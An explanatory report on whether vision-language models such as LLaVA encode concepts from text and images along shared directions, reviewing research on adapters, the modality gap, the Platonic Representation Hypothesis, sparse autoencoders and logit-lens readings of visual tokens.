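# Do vision-language models use a shared code for text and images?

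## How a language model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. A common way to build one is to start with a language model trained only on text and connect it to an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these vectors into a form the language model can accept. Vectors for words and vectors for pieces of the picture then pass through the same layers. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether the model represents text and image features separately or uses "a shared code". With a shared code, the concept "dog" would have the same direction in the model's internal space whether it came from a word or a photograph, and the same later computation would use it.

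Whether text and images share a code matters because researchers have studied text-only language models far more closely than the multimodal models built from them. If the code is shared, much of that knowledge carries over to images. Rajaram and colleagues doubted that it is, because directions computed from words barely changed what their model wrote about a picture.

### From pixels to visual tokens

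*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses a simple form of this design. Its image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder can combine information from any of the patches, so the vector for a patch of fur may also contain information about the rest of the animal.

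The encoder returns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The language model's word vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes), so the adapter converts the patch vectors to that length. In LLaVA-1.5, the adapter is a two-layer perceptron, a very simple kind of neural network, and it processes each patch vector separately. Its output is 576 visual tokens.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) write the complete input as $X = [E_A; E_T]$, where $E_A$ holds the visual tokens and $E_T$ holds the text embeddings. The model looks up each text token (a word or a piece of one) in a table with one fixed vector per vocabulary entry. Visual tokens have no entries in that table and can lie anywhere in the embedding space.

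### Inside the language model

The language model in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers. Neo and colleagues put the language model's share of all the parameters at more than 95 per cent, so nearly all the computation that connects image and answer happens here. At each position $i$ the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

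Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention step's contribution, and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward step's contribution. Because layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, a direction that one layer adds can persist for many layers, and any of them can read it. From here on, "visual token" means the vector at an image position at any layer, including the one the adapter supplied.

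The feed-forward step works on each position alone. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. From each position's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of other positions and mixes their values in proportion to the match:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

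$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is their length. To produce a word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. In normal operation the model never applies $W_U$ to visual tokens, but an analyst can, and much of the evidence for a shared code comes from doing so.

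The causal mask, $M$ in the attention formula, sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical input order as system prompt, image, then question. A visual token can therefore depend on the system prompt and earlier patches, but not on the question.

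Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that when the image comes before the text, the keys and values at image positions do not depend on the text, so the model can compute them once and store them. Each layer's visual tokens are the same whether the user then asks about the colour of a car or the number of dogs. So if a visual token resembles the word "car" at layer 20, the question cannot have caused the resemblance. The model has to select what is relevant to the question at the text positions, as they read from the image.

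All this holds only for text that follows the image. When the same researchers put a text prefix before the image, the visual tokens changed and worked better for tasks such as picking out the object that a phrase describes. In training the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) randomly placed the first question of each conversation before or after the image.

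### Why a visual token need not resemble a word

The first LLaVA used a single matrix as its adapter and was trained in two stages. The first stage adjusted only the matrix, using about 595,000 captioned images. The second adjusted the matrix and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5 was trained in the same two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second.

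In both stages the training signal comes from text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the loss for a sequence of $T$ tokens, the first $N$ of them visual, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T-N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

where $v$ stands for the visual tokens. The sum starts at $N+1$. (LLaVA is stricter still and counts only the tokens of the answer.) This is quite unlike pre-training on text, where the model has to predict the next token at every position and the final vector at every position must therefore point towards some word. No term in the formula scores a prediction at an image position. The loss reaches visual tokens only by way of attention: training changes them insofar as the change helps later text positions to produce the right words. They have to be useful to whatever reads them, and they can be that in a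 format that looks like no word at all. What the last layer writes at an image position has no effect on the answer whatever, since no further layer is left to read it.

Nothing in the loss prevents the adapter's image vectors from resembling word vectors. Pre-training has already fitted the language model's layers to vectors that came from words, so the easiest way to reduce the loss may be for the adapter to produce vectors those layers can already handle. This is the intuition behind a shared code, but we can't tell from the architecture alone whether it is right.

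The adapter's output varies between models. Neo and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that it has no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine vision-language models and found the word embeddings nearest to each visual token. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether any of those words fit the image region. In the models based on OLMo, 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens passed from the input layer onward, while in those based on Qwen2, fewer than 20 per cent passed at any layer.

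Some developers train visual tokens directly. Wang and colleagues add a second loss that trains the model to produce outputs at image positions from which the picture can be reconstructed. *DV-SFT* (2026) uses the words in the image patches as labels for the visual tokens, though it still describes indirect supervision as the typical case. Word-like visual tokens would be expected in a model trained on word labels, so finding them there would be little evidence about ordinary models.

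### Frozen language models that accept images

The idea that words and images might share a code owes much to how little it took to get images into a language model. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained an image encoder from scratch. They passed the training signal back through the language model, so the encoder learned to turn each picture into two vectors that made the model produce the right caption. The combined system answered 29.5 per cent of the questions in VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images, without training on any of them, and 38.2 per cent with four worked examples in the prompt. A control trained on blacked-out images scored slightly lower, at 26.2 and 33.3 per cent. When they let the language model's weights change as well, the results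 got worse (24.0 and 29.2 per cent).

An encoder trained through the language model can adapt to whatever input that model accepts, so its success is little evidence of what the two networks had in common beforehand. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by freezing both the encoder and the language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and training only one linear layer between them to produce captions. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and mix directions, but it can't draw distinctions that the encoder has not already made. They reasoned that if such a layer is enough to produce captions, the two networks must organise concepts in similar ways.

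They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language and scored the captions with CIDEr-D, which gives higher scores to captions that share informative words with human captions of the same picture. They also counted how often the captions for a separate set of animal photographs named the right animal.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score (COCO) | VQAv2, four examples | Right animal named |
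|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | full captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | class labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |

With CLIP, the linear layer scored 47.5 on the captions and beat the researchers' own version of MAGMA, a system that also tunes the encoder and adds trained parts to the language model. But CLIP had learned from captions, so some of the fit with language was already there. BEIT is the cleaner test, and its results are much weaker. On VQAv2 it scored below the 37.0 per cent that GPT-J got with no image. Its mistakes were still reasonable. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was on average as close to the right one in a taxonomy of word meanings as CLIP's wrong guesses were. Further training on image classes raised BEIT's caption score to 51.0. Merullo and colleagues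 concluded that a purely visual encoder shares coarse perceptual properties with the language model, and that finer categories come with exposure to language. They added that the extent of the similarity "is not well understood".

The method itself also has a weakness. Merullo and colleagues describe their experiment as stitching, which means joining two frozen networks with a trained map. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, suspected that such maps don't reproduce the vectors the receiving network expects but find others that happen to give similar results. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching layers of an image classifier to other layers of the same classifier. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Measures based on maps trained for good task performance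 did so in 64 per cent of cases for one architecture and 24 per cent for another, while those based on maps fitted to reproduce the receiving layer's own vectors did so every time. The task-trained maps gave the right answers even though they produced vectors unlike any the receiving network normally handles.

Those were small image classifiers, so the result transfers to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Merullo and colleagues trained their map for task performance, using captions, and Neo and colleagues note that visual tokens typically have much larger norms (lengths) than text tokens. Merullo's map also ran only from image to text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that stitching often works in one direction and fails in the other, and argues that a claim of similarity requires it to work in both.

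A language model might accept images because vision and language networks have arrived at a common structure, or because a large language model can use almost any vectors that carry the right information. Krojer and colleagues still listed both among the open hypotheses in 2026. Choosing between them requires looking at the vectors inside the model.

### Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and ablation

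A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Rajaram and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT, a relative of LLaVA-1.5. They averaged the residual stream over all image positions at one layer and trained a probe to predict from that average which of 1,000 ImageNet categories the image belonged to. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

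A steering vector is a direction that the analyst adds to a model's internal vectors to change its output. Rajaram and colleagues made one by taking the average vector for images of one category and subtracting the average for another. They then added the difference at every image position. When they steered the model towards "pizza", it described a picnic in response to a photograph of hay bales on a farm.

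A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Rajaram and colleagues' autoencoders had about 32,000 features, of which roughly five were active at a time. Researchers can then look up which words and images activate a given feature.

Ablation removes information from a model to see what the model can no longer do without it. The analyst replaces an internal vector with zeros, as Rajaram and colleagues did, or with an average. Neo and colleagues chose an average over the visual tokens of 50,000 images. A vector of zeros doesn't normally occur inside the model, so a failure might be caused by the unusual replacement rather than the missing information.

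## What it would mean for text and images to share a code

People who say that a model has a shared code for text and images may mean quite different things. From the weakest claim to the strongest:

- One space: vectors from both modalities are lists of the same length, so an analyst can add or compare them.
- Similar geometry: things that lie close together in one modality lie close together in the other. If "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "lorry" among the word vectors, the same holds among the vectors for photographs.
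- Same direction: the direction that separates "cat" from "dog" in vectors from text also separates cats from dogs in vectors from images.
- Same use: the later computation that reads this direction when it came from text also reads it when it came from an image.

Text and images share a code in the full sense only if both represent a concept with the same direction and the model uses that direction in the same way for both. A shared vector space is almost no evidence of this. Any LLaVA-type model has one by construction, because the adapter's output must have as many dimensions as a word vector. An encoder that returned random noise of that size would also meet this requirement, even though noise has no geometry in common with words.

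### Cats and dogs in three dimensions

An example with three coordinates shows that one of the other claims can also hold while another fails. Let the text vector for "cat" be (1, 0, 0) and the one for "dog" be (−1, 0, 0). A linear probe trained on these vectors learns to classify a vector as "cat" when its first coordinate is positive.

In case A, the image vector for a cat is (0, 1, 0) and for a dog (0, −1, 0). Cat and dog are exact opposites in both modalities, and rotating one pair by 90 degrees gives the other, so the geometry is identical. A probe trained on images uses the second coordinate and is always right. The probe trained on text uses the first coordinate, which is zero for every image, so it does no better than chance. Text and images can therefore have the same geometry but encode the difference between cat and dog along different directions.

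In case B, the image cat is (1, 0, 5) and the image dog is (−1, 0, 5). The cosine between the text cat and the image cat is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20, while the cosine between the image cat and the image dog is 0.92. By this measure, a photograph of a cat is much more like a photograph of a dog than like the word "cat". The text-trained probe still works perfectly on images. The third coordinate is 5 for every image, so it carries no information about the animal, and subtracting dog from cat gives (2, 0, 0) in both modalities.

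Case C adds a second copy of the information. The image cat is (1, 1, 5), the image dog is (−1, −1, 5), and the later layers identify the animal in a picture from the second coordinate alone. The text-trained probe is again always right. Adding (2, 0, 0), the text direction from dog to cat, to the image dog gives (1, −1, 5). The probe switches to "cat", but the model still answers "dog" because the second coordinate has not changed.

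| Case | Cosine, text cat and image cat | Cosine, cat-minus-dog in text and in images | Text-trained probe on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | fails |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | works |
| C | 0.19 | 0.71 | works |

In case C, the directions only partly overlap, since the image difference (2, 2, 0) is 45 degrees away from the text difference. Directions that coincide exactly can also go unused. If case B holds only at image positions after the last layer, no later computation uses those positions, so adding the text direction there has no effect either.

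### The modality gap

CLIP's image encoder learned alongside a text encoder, and their joint embeddings look a good deal like case B. Take a batch of $N$ pictures and captions, and let $s_{ij}$ be the dot product of picture $i$'s embedding with caption $j$'s, both scaled to length 1. Half of the training loss is then

$$L_{\text{image to text}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \left[ \log \sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} - \frac{s_{ii}}{\tau} \right]$$

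The other half does the same from captions to pictures. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in distance affect the loss. A low loss requires each picture to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. This can happen even when pictures and captions lie in two separate regions, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap*. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For 5,000 picture-caption pairs in CLIP, its length was 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1.

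The gap between image and text outputs exists before training starts. A deep network tends to confine its outputs to a narrow cone. The average cosine between the outputs for two different inputs was 0.56 in a trained image classifier and 0.99 in one with random weights. Each set of random weights produces a different cone, even when the data are the same. The outputs of two encoders therefore start out separated, even if both encoders handle the same kind of data.

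Training does not close the gap. When Liang and colleagues pushed CLIP's text and image embeddings towards each other, the loss rose, although at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two CLIP models from scratch. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings to reduce the gap to 0.04, but it grew to 0.75 during training.

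Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap appeared even in a simulation without the causes proposed in earlier work, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and too little training. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

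The gap's cause matters less to the question of a shared code than its definition as a difference between averages. An offset common to all images, such as the 5 in case B, adds the same amount to every image's dot product with a given caption, so it can't change which image fits the caption best. Liang and colleagues' results agree with this fairly well. Choosing the best gap size for each task raised CLIP's accuracy from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent on one set of everyday objects and from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent on satellite images. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) likewise reports that recent work has found the gap to have at most a weak effect on performance, though it argues that the gap matters for robustness.

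Neither the presence nor the absence of a gap shows whether text and images share a code. In case A, the average of cat and dog is zero in both modalities, so there is no gap, but the cat direction for text is at right angles to the cat direction for images.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A bolder idea is that vision and language models develop similar representations even without joint training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, because the hypothesis treats images and text as two shadows of the same world. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation,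 and deep networks are biased towards simple solutions.

Two separate networks may have vectors of different lengths and unrelated axes, so Huh and colleagues didn't compare the vectors directly. They compared each network's kernel, the table of similarities between its own vectors:

$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j) \rangle, \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j) \rangle$$

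Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ its caption. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The average fraction shared reached only 0.16, and they left open whether that indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

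This is evidence about geometry and nothing further. Turn all the image vectors by 90 degrees, as in case A, and every entry in the image kernel stays the same. The mathematical argument for the hypothesis stops at the same point. It assumes an idealised world of events $z$ that each modality records without loss. In that world, certain contrastive learners for modalities $X$ and $Y$ arrive at

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b) \rangle - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b) \rangle - c_Y$$

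where $K_{\text{PMI}}$ measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict, and $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are constants. But equal inner products fix a set of vectors only up to a rotation or reflection. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) has a theorem of this kind for JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting one representation from another: if both modalities depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the solutions coincide "up to a rotation". *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis more loosely still, as convergence up to some transform. It could be entirely true and every concept could still have one direction in text and another in images.

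The most direct experiment on such a rotation is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which covers 437 pairs of a language model and a vision model trained without text. The researchers fitted one rotation for each direction of transfer, vision to language and language to vision, using ImageNet classes that excluded the 120 test classes and their close relatives. In all 437 pairs, the rotated vectors steered the receiving model towards the intended class in both directions. In one test, adding language-model vectors to image patches raised the target class from an average rank of 495 to 94, while a shuffled control produced no improvement. This is impressive evidence of similar geometry, and it is stronger than a neighbour count because the vectors affected the receiving model. However, the transfer depended on a fitted map, so it is not evidence that the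 two models started with the same directions.

#### How much geometry the modalities share

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that separately trained vision and language models align best in their middle-to-late layers. The alignment persisted when they changed a picture's appearance but fell sharply when they removed objects or scrambled the word order of captions. Averaging several examples of a concept increased it. They call this a "shared semantic code", but in this report's terms it is similar geometry, because the two networks share no later computation.

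*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the reported convergence is an artefact of model size. With a fixed number of samples, many similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers make a close match by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

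Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned that surviving agreement in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a pool of 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because the pool has nothing better. When the team enlarged the pool to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models from the same modality still agreed. With more to choose from, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, and the language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. When the team instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the pool, agreement across modalities held steady as the pool grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On their account, Gröger and colleagues' "local" agreement is the same coarse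 overlap, since ten neighbours out of about a thousand is already a broad selection.

It is also unclear whether larger models will close the gap between text and image representations. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend toward greater alignment levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that alignment across modalities remains far below alignment within one. Training data seems to matter at least as much as model size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, a text network with only 33 million parameters, trained on the text paired with 50 million web images, scored 0.125 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark, about the same as language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

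Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, arguing that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, that the data cause this misalignment, and that scale will not remove it. This seems to conflict with the 437 successful rotations. Both results may be right if, as Koepke and colleagues suggest, the modalities agree on categories but differ within them, because the rotations only had to carry over whole classes. Agreement on classes might be enough for telling cats from dogs but not for answering questions about pose or texture.

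*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that similarity statistics cannot determine what a representation is about. An internal state that occurs for dogs and for foxes at dusk might represent "dog", with some errors, or "dog or fox", and the correlations are the same in either case. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve, which is close to asking how the model uses them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) keeps the claim that representations have aligned structure but drops, as unmotivated, the idea that they converge on an underlying reality. Whether vision-language models use a shared code does not depend on that idea of convergence.

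### Concepts in CLIP-style embeddings

Neighbour counts can't show whether a concept has one direction or two. Sparse autoencoders can help, because each learned feature has an explicit direction and an analyst can check whether it responds to pictures, captions or both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained them on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. For every feature (they call them concepts) they computed a modality score, the image share of its total activity:

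$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. A truly common feature would score about 0.5. In all four models most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the most active ones were almost all specific to one modality.

A feature can fire for only one modality even though its direction is nearly neutral between the two, so separate features don't necessarily mean separate codes. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each such feature's direction to sort pictures from captions, and many did hardly better than chance. They attribute this mismatch to the cut-off in the autoencoder, which keeps the few strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. With the numbers from case B, a feature with the direction (1, 0, −0.1) would point almost exactly along the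 text direction for "cat". The text cat scores 1 on it, and the image cat, (1, 0, 5), scores 0.5. If the cut-off falls at 0.6, the feature fires for the word but never for the picture, and an analyst who looks only at activations will classify it as a text feature.

To find connections that the modality score misses, they defined a Bridge Score for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \cdot \langle d_i, d_j \rangle$$

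The first factor is large if feature $i$ tends to be active for a picture when feature $j$ is active for its caption. The second is the cosine between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. A high score means that the two features tend to be active for matching pictures and captions and have similar directions, like an image feature and a text feature for the same object. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many such bridges, often between clusters of related features rather than one to one. A bridge is weaker than a single common direction because the cosine can be high without being 1.

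Only the common features are reproducible across training runs. Five autoencoders trained on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the average was 0.92 among the 512 most active features, which account for about 99 per cent of all activity. The finding that features specialise by modality is strongest for these common features, where the method is most reliable.

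Reproducible features can still be an artefact of the method. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argued that an ordinary autoencoder tends to miss features common to both modalities. They added a small reward for giving a picture and its caption similar codes. On artificial data that contained common directions, the ordinary autoencoder matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for their version. The two did equally well on data whose paired directions differed between modalities, so the reward doesn't seem to invent common features.

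In six models, the modified autoencoder found mostly features that respond to both pictures and captions, along with a few very active ones specific to one modality. When Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted the modality-specific features, the two groups of embeddings merged. Matching pictures to captions still worked nearly as well as before in five of the models, where recall changed by about 0.02 or less, but recall changed by 0.125 in the smaller version of CLIP. Shifting the groups so that their averages matched had not merged them, so real text and image embeddings differ by more than the constant offset in case B.

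This is decent evidence for common directions in CLIP-style embeddings. The reward favours the kind of feature that Dhimoïla and colleagues were looking for, and they ran their tests on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which lose part of the original embedding. But deleting features is a stricter check than looking at which ones fire, and the matching still mostly worked afterwards.

### From paired encoders to a language model

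None of this settles what happens inside a model like LLaVA, and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave generative models as an open question. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but has Vicuna in place of its text encoder, so the directions that CLIP's images share with its captions may be unrelated to the directions Vicuna uses for words. LLaVA's adapter also works on 576 patch vectors per image, whereas the studies of joint embeddings examine the single image vector that CLIP compares with a caption.

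The adapter could make up for the difference. If the vision and language models have similar geometry, a rotation is enough to make their directions coincide, and an adapter can easily learn a rotation. A shared code would therefore be easy to learn even if only the coarse version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds. But LLaVA's training doesn't require the adapter to learn that rotation, because its loss, unlike CLIP's, doesn't compare image and text vectors directly.

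The largest difference is in how the two systems use their vectors. CLIP compares a picture with a caption by a dot product. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the picture's embedding changes its score with caption $\mathbf{y}$ by $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{y}$, so adding the caption's own direction always raises the score, and Case C, where the text direction is present but ignored, can't occur in CLIP. In a language model, dozens of layers process the visual tokens with their own weight matrices, and any of those matrices can discard a direction that a probe finds easily. When Rajaram and colleagues added text-derived vectors to the visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT, the vectors steered its answers no better than random ones did.

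## Reading visual tokens through the output vocabulary

An analyst can take the vector at an image position and find which word the model would output if this were its final vector. For a patch that shows part of a cat, the word is sometimes "cat".

### The logit lens

This technique is called the logit lens, and researchers first used it on text-only language models. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector $h_i^l$ at any position $i$ and after any layer $l$:

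$$z = W_U h_i^l, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here the score $z_v$ is the dot product of the visual token with word $v$'s row in $W_U$, and $p_v$ is the resulting probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and a patch scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "the" and 0 for "dog". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the patch decodes to "cat".

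If the score of "the" rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become 0.26 for "cat", 0.71 for "the" and 0.04 for "dog", and the patch decodes to "the". It still favours "cat" over "dog" by as much as before. The patch would count as a miss under a measure that uses only the top word, but as a hit under one that compares "cat" with other animals. Published figures vary a good deal for this reason.

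The rows of $W_U$ are text-derived directions, so a hit is evidence that a concept has a similar direction in text and in images. The model uses these directions to predict output words after the last layer. Earlier layers may process their input along quite different directions, and the logit lens doesn't test whether they do.

When the logit lens fails to find a concept in a visual token, the result is harder to interpret than when it succeeds, because the concept can be present in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two text-only language models. Even where the lens seems to work, the same feature may have a different direction in different layers.

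### Patches that decode to words in LLaVA

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 with 170 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. Each image contained an object of 20,000 to 30,000 pixels, roughly half the image's width and a third of its height. At every layer, they checked whether the highest-scoring word for each patch of the object was the object's class. At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7 per cent of the object's patches decoded to the correct class. The best layer was, on average, 25.7 out of 33. The model has 32 layers, so the count of 33 presumably includes the input to the first.

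They repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, with 253 images. Only 6.5 per cent of the object's patches decoded to the correct class, and decoding worked best, on average, at layer 25.1 of 29.

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, 23.7 per cent is far better than chance. But the figure is inflated, because Neo and colleagues used the right answer to pick the best layer for each image. No single layer could do better across all the images, and most would do worse. Even with this advantage, the method failed on three quarters of the object patches in LLaVA and more than nine tenths of those in Qwen2-VL.

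The test counts some good descriptions as failures. On a picture of a person in a sweater, patches decoded to "swe" (the start of "sweater") and to "diam" and "cross", which fit the sweater's pattern if "diam" is the start of "diamond". A child's face in a go-kart gave "look" and "gaz", presumably "gaze". In another picture, patches decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that Llama, a text-only model, tends to pass through English words internally even when it works in another language. These examples are hand-picked from a range of layers, and the researchers made educated guesses about how the word fragments end.

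Neo and colleagues had not expected the logit lens to work on images, because visual tokens are not trained to predict the next word. They suggest that the language model refines visual information "toward language-like representations", and that the hypothesis that transformers build text predictions by gradually promoting concepts in their vocabulary may extend to images. They warn that their results may not carry over to very different architectures or to tasks harder than identifying objects. They are less cautious in calling the pattern a general property of models with adapters, since the evidence comes from two models, one of which decoded correctly 6.5 per cent of the time. Their ablation and attention-blocking experiments test whether the model needs the object's patches, not whether it needs the word directions inside them.

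LLaVA's developers trained its language model on images as well as text, but that training can't fully explain why the model turns patches into words. Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter in their nine models and kept the language model frozen, so its weights had learned only from text. In all three models based on OLMo, the logit lens still gave a fitting word for 60 to 80 per cent of visual tokens at layers 24 and 30. The criterion was much looser than Neo's, since any of the top five words could count and could describe something elsewhere in the picture. Three of the other six models had low rates even at late layers.

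### Real and hallucinated objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, arrived at similar results independently. They wanted to know whether the logit lens can distinguish objects that are in a picture from objects that the model merely claims to see. For each object $o$ they defined an internal confidence:

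$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; \text{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)_o$$

This is the highest probability that the object's word reaches at any image position in any layer. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, whose language model is also frozen, captioned 5,000 COCO images, and the study compared the objects they named correctly with those they hallucinated. The baseline was the probability the model assigned to the word when writing it in the caption. The study later added two newer models, with 500 images each.

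The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Probability when writing the word | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

On a second measure, mean average precision, internal confidence scored 0.78 in InstructBLIP, compared with 0.53 for the baseline, and 0.60 in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.49. So the visual tokens carry information, readable along word directions, that the model's certainty about its caption does not reveal. The advantage is smaller in the newer models, where the baseline is no longer close to guessing. In LLaVA-1.5, a real object gets higher internal confidence than a hallucinated one only about two times in three.

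These results are compatible with most patches failing to decode. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image positions and 32 layers, so internal confidence is the maximum of more than 18,000 readings, and one strong reading anywhere is enough to make it high. For names with several tokens, Jiang and colleagues also took the maximum, using the most probable token of the name. They acknowledge that this adds noise when several words share a token. For example, a patch of a real dog could raise the score for "hot dog".

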